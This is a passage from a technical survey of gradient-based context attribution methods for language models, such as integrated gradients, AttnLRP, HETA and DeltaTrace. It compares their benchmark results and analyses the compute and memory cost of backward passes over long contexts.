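Here j is one coordinate of the embeddings, and a token's contribution is the sum over its coordinates. A program approximates the integral using several points along the line, each of which requires a forward and a backward pass.

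In the saturation example, the average slope at the five points z = 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 is 0.0499. Multiplying it by the distance of 10 gives 0.499, almost exactly the true drop. Nearly four fifths of this comes from the point at z = 1, where the function is still steep. In the redundancy example, x₁ and x₂ rise together from 0 to 1. The derivative with respect to x₁ falls from 1 to 0 and averages 0.5, so each passage gets a contribution of 0.5.

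These contributions add up to the total change because of the chain rule. A small step along the line changes F by the sum of each coordinate's derivative times its movement, so adding up all the steps gives

Σⱼ IGⱼ = F(x) − F(x′)

This property is called completeness. It fixes the total but not how the method divides it. If the path added passage 1 first and passage 2 afterwards, passage 1 would get the full contribution of 1 and passage 2 would get 0, and the total would be the same. The shares are equal because the path moves both inputs at the same rate.

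Completeness does not guarantee a good ranking. In the deletion tests of *Jacobian Scopes*, the plain gradient norm beat integrated gradients in 7 of 12 comparisons. This may be because the points along the integration path are blends of embeddings that correspond to no text, so gradients there may be a poor guide to how the model treats real prompts.

The method also needs a lot of time and memory. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, say that explaining a single 5,000-token generation takes more than ten hours. Even with 400 GB of GPU memory, integrated gradients ran out of memory on most of their test samples, so they could not measure its faithfulness.

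### Relevance propagation as a modified gradient

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) takes only one backward pass. It starts with the model's output, treats it as an amount of "relevance", and passes it back from layer to layer in such a way that little or none is lost. In a linear layer, the output zⱼ is the sum of the terms xᵢwᵢⱼ, and each input receives relevance in proportion to its term:

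Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ

This looks unlike back-propagation, but the two are closely related. If one writes each relevance as a value times a slope, so that Rⱼ = zⱼmⱼ, the rule becomes

Rᵢ = xᵢ × Σⱼ wᵢⱼmⱼ

By the chain rule, the sum is the slope at xᵢ, so LRP is the same as gradient times input for linear layers.

The difference lies in the other operations. Achtibat and colleagues worked out rules for transformers in 2024 and called the result AttnLRP. One can rewrite these rules as slopes in the same way:

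| Operation | Slope in back-propagation | Slope in AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layer | w | w |
| Activation function h = f(z) | f′(z) | f(z) / z |
| Product c = ab, slope for a | b | b / 2 |
| Normalisation x / r(x) | Includes the change in r | 1 / r, with r held constant |
| Softmax | Ordinary derivative | Ordinary derivative |

A program can run AttnLRP as an ordinary backward pass with these slopes swapped in, then multiply the result by the embeddings. AttnLRP is therefore a modified form of gradient times input and takes about the same amount of compute.

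AttnLRP's slope for activation functions, the output divided by the input, helps where the function is flat. SiLU, an activation function used in many language models, is z × sigmoid(z). Its minimum is near z = −1.28, where the derivative is 0 and back-propagation stops. The function's value there is −0.28, so AttnLRP uses a slope of −0.28 / −1.28, or about 0.22, and the relevance passes through.

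AttnLRP takes no reference input, but its rules implicitly compare the original run with a state in which the activations are zero. The ratio f(z)/z is the slope of the line from the origin to the current point on the curve, and b/2 is the average of b and zero. No prompt would put the model in that zero-activation state.

The softmax rule is an exception because it uses the local derivative, and it can lose relevance. In the three-token attention example from the section on gradients, where the output was 1.47, the AttnLRP rules give the tokens scores of 1.21, 0 and −0.05. These scores add up to only 1.15 because the rest is lost in the softmax, so they do not fully account for the output.

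### Second derivatives in HETA

Another way to correct a gradient is to add information about how the slope changes. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) does this with the Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives of F. For a context of 10,000 tokens with 4,096 numbers each, the Hessian would have more than 10¹⁵ entries, so HETA never computes all of it. It multiplies the Hessian by a few random vectors, which takes little more than additional backward passes, and estimates each token's curvature from the results.

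The score of context token i combines three quantities:

scoreᵢ = Mᵢ × (0.5 Sᵢ + 0.5 Iᵢ)

Sᵢ is the curvature. Iᵢ is the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after masking the token. Mᵢ, which Pramanik and colleagues call the gate, is the token's share of the attention that reaches the target position through all the layers, weighted by the size of the vectors the heads move. None of the three can be negative, so HETA does not distinguish tokens that support the prediction from tokens that oppose it.

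Pramanik and colleagues justify using the Hessian by pointing to regions where a function is flat. Their example is max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 2), which is 0 at the point (0, 0) and has a gradient of 0 there, although moving to (2.1, 0) raises it to 0.1. Integrated gradients also gives 0 if the reference is (−1, −1), because the function is 0 along the whole line between the two points. But this means the function has the same value at the reference and the input, so there is no difference to attribute. The example is therefore better evidence that the choice of reference matters than that integrated gradients is defective.

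Second derivatives are also local. In this example, like the gradient, they are 0 at the original point. For the saturated sigmoid at z = 10, the second derivative is about −0.00005, which has about the same magnitude as the slope. HETA would still detect the passage because masking it produces a KL divergence of about 0.69. Masking, not the Hessian, provides this correction, and it requires a forward pass per token.

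In the redundancy example, masking a single passage changes nothing, and F is linear in each variable separately. The mixed second derivative with respect to x₁ and x₂, which is −1, captures the redundancy. Pramanik and colleagues include mixed terms in their theoretical definition of curvature, but the estimator they describe keeps only the terms within a single token. With that estimator, HETA scores both passages 0.

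Their experiments used four models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The table shows results for the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J on LongRA, a dataset in which distracting sentences separate related words such as "Japan" and "Tokyo". Soft-NC and Soft-NS adapt the soft deletion tests to text generation, and their values can fall outside 0 to 1. The last column uses ordinary deletion of the highest-scored tokens. Higher values are better in all columns.

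| Method | Soft-NC | Soft-NS | Ordinary deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1.87 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Attention rollout | 0.41 | −0.01 | 0.53 |
| ContextCite | 1.42 | 0.03 | 0.54 |
| ReAGent | 1.68 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| HETA | 10.3 | 2.31 | 0.60 |

HETA came first on every measure, but the size of its lead varied widely. On Soft-NC it scored more than five times as high as any other method in the table, while on ordinary deletion it was only slightly ahead of ReAGent, which replaces tokens with plausible alternatives. Huang and Chan found that soft tests favour methods with generally high scores, and Pramanik and colleagues did not correct for this.

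A second test used 2,000 prompts that joined an irrelevant story to a science passage containing the answer. GPT-4o and GPT-5 marked the words needed for the answer. The measure was these words' share of the total score minus the story's share. Since the scores are non-negative and add up to one, the result must lie between −1 and 1. Pramanik and colleagues report values from 4.25 to 5.10 for HETA and up to 3.78 for other methods, so these figures cannot be the measure they define.

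An intervention test is more informative. Pramanik and colleagues replaced what the highest-ranked tokens passed to the target position with values from another run, then measured how much the log-probability of the correct token dropped. For GPT-J, the rank correlation between attribution scores and these drops was 0.78 for HETA and 0.41 for plain gradients. HETA's correlation was only 0.53 without the gate that traces attention, so much of the improvement came from that gate.

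Another test measured how often a known piece of evidence was among the five highest-scored tokens after such a swap. Averaged over all four models, the rate was 86% for HETA, 77% without the Hessian, 73% without the masking and 70% without the gate. Second derivatives therefore helped, but less than the other two parts.

The reported running times are hard to reconcile with the method. HETA took 455 seconds for 1,000 prompts of 512 tokens with GPT-J, or less than half a second per prompt. Masking each token in turn would require 512 forward passes per prompt, which would take several seconds even at the theoretical peak speed of the graphics processor used.

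### Secant slopes in DeltaTrace

Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DELTATRACE*, keep the answer fixed and run the model on the original prompt and on a reference prompt in which an end-of-sequence token replaces each context token. They then use a single modified backward pass to divide ΔF, the difference between the answer's two log-probabilities, among the context tokens.

Ordinary back-propagation multiplies derivatives, which are slopes of tangents. DeltaTrace uses secants, the straight lines through two points on a curve. For an activation function h = f(a), its slope is

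(h₁ − h₀) / (a₁ − a₀)

where 1 stands for the original run and 0 for the reference run. If the two inputs are equal, DeltaTrace uses the derivative. For the saturated sigmoid, the secant slope is (0.99995 − 0.5) / 10, or about 0.05. Multiplying it by the change in z gives the exact drop in p.

Attention takes more work because two things change at once. A head's output is Y = PV, where P contains the attention weights and V the value vectors, and masking the context changes both. Writing Δ for the original minus the reference gives

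ΔY = P₀ΔV + ΔP V₀ + ΔP ΔV

The last term is an interaction that belongs to neither change alone. DeltaTrace splits it equally, which produces averages over the two runs, P̄ and V̄:

ΔY = P̄ΔV + ΔP V̄

The backward rules are the usual ones for a product, with these averages in place of the original values. If m stands for the slope of F with respect to the quantity in its subscript, then

m_V = P̄ᵀm_Y

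m_P = m_Y V̄ᵀ

The softmax that produces the weights has its own rule. For weight pᵢ, let

ℓᵢ = (pᵢ,₁ − pᵢ,₀) / (log pᵢ,₁ − log pᵢ,₀)

This is the logarithmic mean of the weight in the two runs. The slope for the attention logit aᵢ is then

m_a,ᵢ = ℓᵢ × (m_P,ᵢ − m̄)

where m̄ is the average of the slopes m_P, weighted by ℓ. The ordinary derivative has the same form, with pᵢ in place of ℓᵢ.

The three-token example shows the effect. Token 1 had an attention logit of 2 and a value of 2. Replacing both with 0 lowers the output by 1.80, but gradient times input predicted 2.41. The table applies DeltaTrace's rules to this change:

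| | Slope for the logit | Slope for the value | Contribution of token 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivatives | 0.42 | 0.79 | 2.41 |
| Secants | 0.34 | 0.56 | 1.80 |

The secant slopes are smaller because they take into account that token 1 loses attention as its embedding moves towards zero.

At the end of the backward pass, DeltaTrace multiplies the slope at each token's embedding eᵢ by the difference between the original and reference embeddings. The results add up to the measured difference:

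Aᵢ = m_eᵢ · Δeᵢ

Σᵢ Aᵢ = ΔF

Liang and colleagues call this identity "conservation". It holds because every rule reproduces the exact change in an operation's output, so the total stays the same at each step from the output back to the inputs.

Conservation has the same limits as completeness. The equal split is a convention, because giving the whole interaction term to the weights or to the values would also preserve the total. The equal split gives each of the two redundant passages 0.5, as integrated gradients does, but it takes two forward passes and one backward pass, while integrated gradients takes one of each for every point along a line.

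Because the contributions have signs and a common unit, they can be summed over a passage. This gives a long irrelevant passage less of an advantage than it has with norms. A negative total means the passage made the answer less likely.

### DeltaTrace's results on Qwen3-8B

Liang and colleagues tested DeltaTrace on 1,243 examples that Pan and colleagues had released with FlashTrace, a method that follows importance back through a model's reasoning. Most come from RULER, a set of artificial tasks. In the retrieval tasks, the model has to find sentences such as "The special magic number for X is Y" in irrelevant text. The sentences cover either two to eight keys (X) or two to eight values (Y) of one key. In the variable-tracking tasks, the model has to follow a chain of variable assignments. The examples also include HotpotQA and MoreHopQA questions, which require combining facts, and competition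 problems from MATH.

The table compares three of the seven methods for Qwen3-8B. A lower RISE is better. Evidence recovery is in per cent.

| Task | RISE, AttnLRP | RISE, FlashTrace | RISE, DeltaTrace | Recovery, FlashTrace | Recovery, DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 keys | 0.196 | 0.068 | 0.072 | 46.3 | 67.2 |
| 4 keys | 0.263 | 0.113 | 0.145 | 39.6 | 47.2 |
| 8 keys | 0.377 | 0.352 | 0.429 | 7.7 | 13.6 |
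| 2 values | 0.140 | 0.069 | 0.060 | 53.5 | 77.8 |
| 4 values | 0.193 | 0.070 | 0.059 | 49.4 | 56.8 |
| 8 values | 0.285 | 0.183 | 0.116 | 19.5 | 25.2 |
| Variables, 2 steps | 0.319 | 0.132 | 0.100 | 72.4 | 93.8 |
| Variables, 4 steps | 0.324 | 0.110 | 0.101 | 68.3 | 71.3 |
| Variables, 6 steps | 0.338 | 0.122 | 0.111 | 82.2 | 95.4 |
| Variables, 10 steps | 0.357 | 0.143 | 0.140 | 83.4 | 90.5 |
| HotpotQA | 0.155 | 0.033 | 0.028 | 75.0 | 85.4 |
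| MATH | 0.368 | 0.349 | 0.232 | – | – |
| MoreHopQA | 0.286 | 0.128 | 0.070 | – | – |

DeltaTrace had the lowest RISE of all seven methods on 10 of the 13 tasks and the lowest MAS on 11. The three exceptions on RISE were the tasks with several keys, although DeltaTrace recovered more of the evidence than FlashTrace on those tasks. With eight keys, it found almost twice as much evidence as FlashTrace, but deleting its highest-scored tokens lowered the answer's probability more slowly. Tokens outside the planted sentences evidently also affect the model's answers in these tasks.

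The deletion test suits DeltaTrace particularly well. It replaces tokens with the end-of-sequence token until the whole context is masked, and this fully masked context is DeltaTrace's reference input. DeltaTrace also explains the whole response, including the model's reasoning, and the test measures the probability of that same response. AttnLRP's RISE figures match to three decimals those of Pan and colleagues, who computed AttnLRP's scores for the final answer only. Part of the large gap between AttnLRP and DeltaTrace may therefore come from explaining only the final answer instead of the whole response.

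The comparison also leaves out plain gradients and integrated gradients, so it doesn't show directly how much secant slopes improve on derivatives. Pan and colleagues had set the RULER contexts at 1,024 tokens. TracLLM's test used documents of more than 10,000 words, and gradient scores did little better than chance on it with Llama 3.1. Nobody has run DeltaTrace on that test.

Liang and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3.5-9B, which replaces some attention layers with a recurrent memory. DeltaTrace has separate rules for this memory, which also split interactions equally between the inputs. DeltaTrace had a lower RISE than FlashTrace on 9 of 13 tasks and a lower MAS on 12. On HotpotQA, it selected all the supporting sentences for 95.8% of the questions, compared with 58.3% for FlashTrace.

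DeltaTrace and FlashTrace use similar amounts of time and memory. On 16 examples with Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace took 11.40 seconds in total and FlashTrace took 12.16 seconds, but this is too few examples to establish which is faster in general. Peak memory was 18.76 GB for DeltaTrace and 21.49 GB for FlashTrace, most of it used by the model's weights.

### How the measure changes the ranking

AttnLRP's results on variable tracking depend almost entirely on who measured them. The table shows the share of the evidence that it and FlashTrace recovered, in per cent, according to each paper:

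| Chain length | AttnLRP, Pan and colleagues | FlashTrace, Pan and colleagues | AttnLRP, Liang and colleagues | FlashTrace, Liang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 21.2 | 69.8 | 83.4 | 72.4 |
| 4 steps | 22.9 | 75.5 | 70.5 | 68.3 |
| 6 steps | 20.2 | 65.9 | 84.6 | 82.2 |
| 10 steps | 17.3 | 51.4 | 77.3 | 83.4 |
| Average | 20.4 | 65.7 | 79.0 | 76.6 |

Pan and colleagues found that FlashTrace recovered more than three times as much evidence as AttnLRP. Liang and colleagues used the same model and tasks, but found that AttnLRP did slightly better on average.

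The two papers differ in how many tokens a method may select. Pan and colleagues always allowed the top 10% of the input, while Liang and colleagues allowed 20% for chains of six steps and 30% for chains of ten. But on the two shorter chains, where both allowed 10%, AttnLRP's recovery still rose from about 22% to between 70% and 83%.

A more likely explanation is that the two tests ranked different sets of tokens. Liang and colleagues ranked only the tokens in the body of the passage, whereas Pan and colleagues ranked the whole input. If AttnLRP gives high scores to the question or the instructions, those tokens would make up most of its selection in Pan and colleagues' test. Neither group checked whether it does. Ranking only the passages is the more relevant test for someone who wants to cite retrieved passages, since they would not need to cite the question.

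The ranking also changes on HotpotQA. Pan and colleagues report that FlashTrace recovered 38% of the evidence tokens and AttnLRP 19%. Liang and colleagues instead measured how often a method selected every supporting sentence within 30% of the text. AttnLRP did so on 87.5% of the 48 questions, DeltaTrace on 85.4% and FlashTrace on 75.0%, so AttnLRP led DeltaTrace by one question.

### The choice of reference input

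A common objection to contributions is that they depend on a reference input that researchers choose more or less arbitrarily. In the saturation example, the passage contributes 0.5 if the reference lowers z to 0. If the reference only lowers z to 5, perhaps because it leaves some related text in place, the contribution is 0.007. If the reference contains documents that contradict the passage and lower z to −10, the contribution is almost 1. All three figures are correct, because each measures the passage's effect relative to a different reference.

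Masking a token also differs from leaving it out. As in deletion tests, the model's output may change partly because the masked prompt is unusual. In the three-token example, token 2 contributes 0 if the reference replaces its embedding with zeros, but −0.17 if the reference omits it.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, tested integrated gradients on small networks with two references. One set every feature to zero, its average value in the tables they used, and the other set every feature to its minimum. The zero reference generally did worse, though both were often close to random guessing. They conclude that knowing the right reference in advance requires detailed knowledge of the data and the model.

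The objection is weaker for retrieved context because there is a natural reference, the same question with no documents. Asking what the documents contributed means asking how likely the answer would have been without them. MIRAGE uses this comparison to find context-sensitive tokens. DeltaTrace cannot use it directly because the method requires a counterpart for every token at the same position, so masking the documents is a compromise. Computing ΔF once with the documents masked and once with them deleted would show how much the compromise matters.

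Averaging the contributions over several references makes the result less dependent on any one of them but harder to interpret. Using gradients instead doesn't avoid the problem, since gradient times input also uses an arbitrary baseline of zero, and gradient norms describe only very small changes.

### What complete attributions cannot show

Bilodeau and colleagues also proved that a large class of attribution methods can be no better than guessing at a basic task. Their theorem covers methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. Linearity means that if the model's output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, which is based on Shapley values, have both properties.

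The task is to tell from a feature's score how the model responds when that feature changes within some range around its current value. For example, does the output rise or fall? Bilodeau and colleagues treat this as a statistical test between two possible behaviours. Specificity is the worst-case probability of recognising the first behaviour, and sensitivity, in the statistical sense, is the worst-case probability of recognising the second. For any test based on such scores,

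specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Flipping a coin achieves 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit.

Suppose a model F has a single input, with a current value of 1 and a reference value of 0. Completeness requires the input's score to be F(1) − F(0), regardless of the model's output in between. One model's output might rise steadily from 0 to 1 as the input increases, while another's might rise to 1.5 at the halfway point and then fall to 1. Both give the input a score of 1, but a small increase in the input from its current value would raise the first model's output and lower the second's. The proof generalises this example by constructing a model with any chosen behaviour near the current input and any chosen score, adjusting the model's output between that region and the reference to produce the score.

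The theorem requires that the reference lie outside the range of interest and that the class of models include simple piecewise linear functions, which neural networks can represent. The example with one input also applies to DeltaTrace, which Bilodeau and colleagues do not discuss, because DeltaTrace is complete. Plain gradients are not complete, and for small enough changes they always pass the test.

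Attribution methods might still work better on trained models than on the ones in the proof. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets, and found that SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance on almost all of them. Gradients and two other local methods were sometimes much better on the tabular data, but no method did much better than chance on the images. The networks were small classifiers and the tests changed single features, such as one pixel, so the results may not carry over to whole passages in a language model.

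The main reply is that the theorem concerns the response to changes near the current input, while a contribution describes the change from the reference to the original. In the one-input example, the score of 1 correctly gives the effect of returning to the reference. DeltaTrace's deletion results are also evidence that complete scores can rank tokens well in practice, although nothing guarantees it.

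When there are several passages, completeness fixes only the sum of their contributions, so the contributions alone don't determine how much the target score would change if one passage were removed. For example, a passage with a contribution of 0.5 could be one of two redundant passages, in which case removing it alone changes nothing, or one of two independent passages, in which case removing it lowers the score by 0.5.

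Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on inputs chosen to test it. In one of their examples, detecting whether a model is sensitive to small changes in ten features takes about 20,000 runs. Testing the effect of removing whole passages can take far fewer. With two passages, three additional runs (without the first, without the second, and without both) are enough to tell redundant passages from independent ones. But each further passage doubles the number of combinations.

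## The cost of one backward pass over a long context

Most of DeltaTrace's test prompts had about a thousand tokens, while retrieved contexts can be hundreds of times longer. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) lists context windows of 256,000 tokens for Kimi K2.6 and 1 million for GLM 5.2, two models with public weights. Whether gradients are practical at such lengths depends on how much time and memory a backward pass takes.

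One backward pass covers all the passages, however many there are. Methods that alter M components one at a time need M forward passes, which *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) calls prohibitive for long contexts.

### Counting operations

The example model here has 32 layers, a hidden size of 4,096, 32 attention heads and about 8 billion weights, which is close to Llama 3.1 8B. Most of the weights belong to matrices that multiply the vector at each position separately. Each of these weights is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, so this part of the forward pass requires about 2 operations per weight per token.

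Attention works on pairs of positions. For a context of T tokens and a hidden size of d, computing the attention logits for all pairs in one layer takes about 2T²d operations, and adding up the weighted values takes the same again. Half of the pairs drop out because a position draws only on itself and earlier positions. With N weights and L layers, the total is

forward pass ≈ 2NT + 2LdT²

The linear term is larger for short contexts and the quadratic term is larger for long ones. In the example, the two terms are equal at about 61,000 tokens.

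The backward pass affects the two terms differently. If a layer computes y = Wx and g is the gradient at y, training needs two products, Wᵀg for the gradient at the input and gxᵀ for the gradient at the weights. Each product takes 2 operations per weight per token. Attribution doesn't update the weights, so it skips gxᵀ, and the linear term is the same as in the forward pass.

There is nothing to skip in the attention term, because it comes from multiplying activations by each other. *LazyFlash* (2026) counts two large matrix products in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. *FlashAttention-2* (2023) counts five in the backward pass, because it recomputes the attention logits instead of storing them. With five products,

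backward pass ≈ 2NT + 5LdT²

The table gives the resulting counts in quadrillions (10¹⁵) of operations:

| Context length in tokens | Forward, linear term | Forward, attention term | Backward, both terms | Backward relative to forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 1.2 |
| 32,768 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 1.23 | 1.5 |
| 131,072 | 2.1 | 4.5 | 13.4 | 2.0 |
| 524,288 | 8.4 | 72 | 189 | 2.3 |

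A backward pass to the inputs takes about as long as a forward pass only when the context is short. At 131,072 tokens it takes twice as long, and each further doubling of the context nearly quadruples the time.

### What takes up the memory

Most of the derivatives in a backward pass depend on values from the forward pass. The slope of an activation function, for example, depends on its input. The simplest implementation keeps every such value until the backward pass reaches it.

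The attention weights take by far the most space. With 32 heads, 32,768 tokens and 2 bytes per number, one layer has

32 × 32,768² × 2 bytes ≈ 69 GB

of attention weights, and all 32 layers together have about 2,200 GB. The hidden states, which are the vectors that pass from one layer to the next, take up far less. For all layers together they need

32 × 32,768 × 4,096 × 2 bytes ≈ 8.6 GB

Each layer also produces queries, keys, values and the intermediate results of its feed-forward block, which transforms each position separately. Together these take up about 4 GB per layer, based on the sizes that *Untied Ulysses* (Ghadia, Abraham and colleagues, 2026) gives for a typical transformer.

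The output logits also use a lot of memory in training, because training predicts the next token at every position. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of 128,256 entries, so the logits for 32,768 positions take about 17 GB in 32-bit numbers. Attribution needs only the logits that predict the answer, which take 0.15 GB for a 300-token answer.

The model's 8 billion weights take 16 GB, or 2 bytes each, and attribution needs only these 2 bytes per weight. Training also stores gradients for the weights and the optimiser's running averages. Bekman, Rajbhandari and colleagues (2025), in *Arctic Long Sequence Training*, count 18 bytes per weight in a common training set-up, or 144 GB for 8 billion weights.

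| | 32,768 tokens | 131,072 tokens | How to reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 16 GB | 16 GB | Move them to the computer's main memory |
| Attention weights, all layers | 2,200 GB | 35,000 GB | Recompute them in blocks |
| Other values inside the layers | 125 GB | 500 GB | Recompute one layer at a time |
| Hidden states between layers | 8.6 GB | 34 GB | Move them to the computer's main memory |
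| Logits at every position | 17 GB | 67 GB | Compute them only for the answer |

With both kinds of recomputation and logits for the answer only, the pass needs about 29 GB of memory at 32,768 tokens. At 131,072 tokens, it needs about 66 GB plus space for the gradients inside the layer being processed, a total that is about the limit of an 80 GB GPU.

### FlashAttention

*FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) showed how to compute exact attention without writing the full matrix of attention weights to the GPU's large, slower memory. Each processor on a GPU has a small, much faster memory, which holds 192 kilobytes on Nvidia's A100. FlashAttention splits the queries, keys and values into blocks that fit there and processes them one at a time, a method called tiling.

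Softmax makes this difficult, because it divides by a sum over all tokens. For each position and head, FlashAttention therefore keeps the largest attention logit so far, m, and the sum ℓ of the exponentials of all logits so far, each taken relative to m. If two blocks have the partial outputs o₁ and o₂, they combine as follows:

m = max(m₁, m₂)

ℓ = e^(m₁ − m) ℓ₁ + e^(m₂ − m) ℓ₂

o = (e^(m₁ − m) ℓ₁o₁ + e^(m₂ − m) ℓ₂o₂) / ℓ

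The three-token example had logits (2, 0, 0) and values (2, 0, −1). If token 1 is one block and tokens 2 and 3 are the other, the first block has m₁ = 2, ℓ₁ = 1 and o₁ = 2. The second has m₂ = 0, ℓ₂ = 2 and o₂ = −0.5. The combined sum is 1 + 2e⁻² = 1.27, and the output is (2 − 0.135) / 1.27 = 1.47, the same as before.

The backward pass needs the attention weights again, and FlashAttention recomputes them block by block from the queries, the keys and the stored values of m and ℓ. At 32,768 tokens, m and ℓ take about 8 MB per layer, compared with 69 GB for the attention weights.

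Recomputation adds operations but still saves time, because a GPU spends longer moving the large matrix in and out of memory than computing it. Dao and colleagues timed a forward and a backward pass of attention for GPT-2 medium with sequences of 1,024 tokens. FlashAttention raised the number of operations from 66.6 to 75.2 billion but cut memory traffic from 40.3 to 4.4 GB and the time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds. With FlashAttention, memory use grows in proportion to context length, while time still grows with its square.

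Gradient attribution can use FlashAttention without change, since the gradients are the same up to rounding. Methods that read the attention weights can't, because FlashAttention doesn't store them. *AttnTrace* (2025) reports that averaging attention weights over a context of 30,000 tokens took 74.8 GB of memory with Llama 3.1 8B, and that working on samples of the context reduced this to 39.9 GB. Pramanik and colleagues' HETA method has the same problem, because its gate follows the attention weights through every layer.

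### Recomputing whole layers

FlashAttention does not reduce the memory used by the other values inside the layers, about 125 GB in the example. Activation checkpointing does. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2016) proposed it for very deep networks in *Training Deep Nets with Sublinear Memory Cost*. The program keeps the activations at a few points in the network and recomputes the rest when the backward pass needs them. With n layers, it can keep about √n of these points and recompute about √n layers at a time, so memory grows with √n. This requires one extra forward pass. For an image network with 1,000 layers, it reduced memory from 48 GB to 7 GB.

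Software for transformers usually keeps only the hidden states between all the layers, because the values inside a layer take about fifteen times as much space as the hidden states that enter it. Just before the backward pass reaches a layer, the program recomputes the values inside it by running the layer forward again from its input. In the example, this reduces the memory for these values from 125 GB to 4 GB. The hidden states take another 8.6 GB.

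In *StreamBP*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) timed back-propagation through the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3. With 6,000 tokens, it took 2.0 seconds without checkpointing and 2.5 seconds with it. The relative increase should be larger for attribution, whose backward pass requires less computation than that of training. By the counts above, checkpointing's extra forward pass adds about 40% to the operations at 32,768 tokens and 33% at 131,072.

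In long contexts, recomputing attention takes most of the extra time. A program can avoid this by also storing each layer's attention output, which is no larger than the hidden states. When Ghadia and colleagues did this for Llama 3 8B with a 512,000-token context, training ran 23% faster and used only 2% more memory.

At 500,000 tokens, the values inside one layer of the example model would take about 60 GB of memory. The feed-forward block handles each position separately, so the program can run it on one slice of the context at a time. Bekman and colleagues tested this on one feed-forward block with 256,000 tokens and needed about a tenth of the memory.

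StreamBP extends slicing to attention. It computes a layer's keys and values once, then processes the queries slice by slice and adds up the gradients to get the exact result. At 24,000 tokens it was 13% faster than ordinary checkpointing, because it computes attention logits for each slice only up to the slice's end.

### Offloading and splitting the sequence

Once a program recomputes everything inside the layers, the hidden states between them are the main use of memory that grows with context length. Offloading moves these states to the computer's main memory during the forward pass and fetches them back during the backward pass, so peak GPU memory no longer depends on the number of layers. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) reports that offloading raised the maximum sequence length in a training run from 48,000 to 72,000 tokens on the same hardware, with no loss of efficiency.

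The transfers take less time relative to the computation as contexts get longer, because the amount of data grows with T and the attention computation with T². Ghadia and colleagues compared Ulysses, a method for splitting a sequence across GPUs, with FPDT, which moves data between the GPU and main memory much more often. FPDT was half as fast as Ulysses at 128,000 tokens but only about 5% slower at 3 million.

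Main memory eventually runs out too. Bekman and colleagues calculate that the hidden states of Llama 70B for a sequence of 3 million tokens would take 915 GiB of main memory on each of four machines.

Several GPUs can each process part of the context, and only attention needs data from the other parts. In Ring Attention, the GPUs pass keys and values around in a circle until each has received all of them. In Ulysses, the GPUs exchange data before attention so that each has the whole sequence for some of the heads, then reverse the exchange afterwards. Ghadia and colleagues save further memory by processing only a few heads at a time and reusing the same memory for the next ones. These methods divide the operations among the GPUs without reducing the total.

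### The longest sequences so far

The published limits come from training. Luo and colleagues measured the longest sequence that fits on one GPU with 80 GB, using the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3:

| Method | Training all weights | Original weights frozen |
|---|---|---|
| No checkpointing | 3,400 tokens | 5,100 tokens |
| Checkpointing | 15,700 tokens | 30,600 tokens |
| StreamBP | 72,000 tokens | 142,400 tokens |

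The last column, for LoRA, is the closest to attribution. LoRA trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

Even those limits are probably too low for attribution, mainly because they include memory for logits that attribution doesn't need. Luo and colleagues found that ordinary checkpointing keeps the logits in both 16-bit and 32-bit form along with their gradient, using 10 bytes per entry. Qwen 3 has about 152,000 vocabulary entries, so the logits for 30,600 tokens would take about 46 of the 80 GB. An attribution program that computes logits only for the answer could use most of that space for a longer context.

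Other groups reached much longer sequences by combining several of these techniques:

| Source | Model | Hardware | Longest sequence | Time per training step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bekman and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 1 H100 (80 GB) | 500,000 tokens | 17 minutes |
| Bekman and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 8 H100s | 3.7 million tokens | 1.8 hours |
| Ghadia and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 8 H100s | 5 million tokens | about 1.8 hours |
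| Bekman and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 32 H100s | 15 million tokens | 7.4 hours |

Without tiling and hidden-state offloading, Bekman and colleagues reached 32,000 tokens on a single H100. The 500,000-token step would take almost as long for attribution as for training. Attribution doesn't need the weight gradients, but they account for only about 2% of the operations at that length, while attention accounts for about 90%.

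Once a long context fits in memory, computation time becomes the limit. In *Out of the Memory Barrier*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) process a sequence in chunks, keep only the keys and values of each chunk, and recompute everything else in the backward pass. They report a maximum of 4 million tokens for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 with exact attention on one H200, a GPU with 141 GB of memory. But a training step took 261 seconds with 128,000 tokens and 1,016 seconds with 256,000. If the time keeps nearly quadrupling with each doubling of the length, a step with 4 million tokens would take nearly three days.

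Attribution experiments have used far shorter contexts. Pan and colleagues' integrated gradients ran out of memory with 400 GB, although a single gradient for an 8-billion-parameter model at 32,768 tokens should need less than 40 GB. Their implementation probably caused the failure, for example by storing all activations or processing many points of the integration path at once.

Larger models need even more memory. Llama 70B has 80 layers and a hidden size of 8,192, so its hidden states take five times as much memory as those in the example, and its weights take 140 GB. The published version of StreamBP also does not work with mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Several of the open models that Belcak and colleagues tested are of this type.

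### Why a serving system can't supply the gradient

Attribution needs more than a backward pass, even though the serving system has already run the model on every token of the prompt and the answer, because the system keeps little of what the model computed. It stores each token's keys and values in the key-value cache, and the model uses them to compute attention for later tokens. According to *vToken* (2026), this cache takes about 0.8 MB per token for a LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters, or more than 25 GB for a context of 32,000 tokens.

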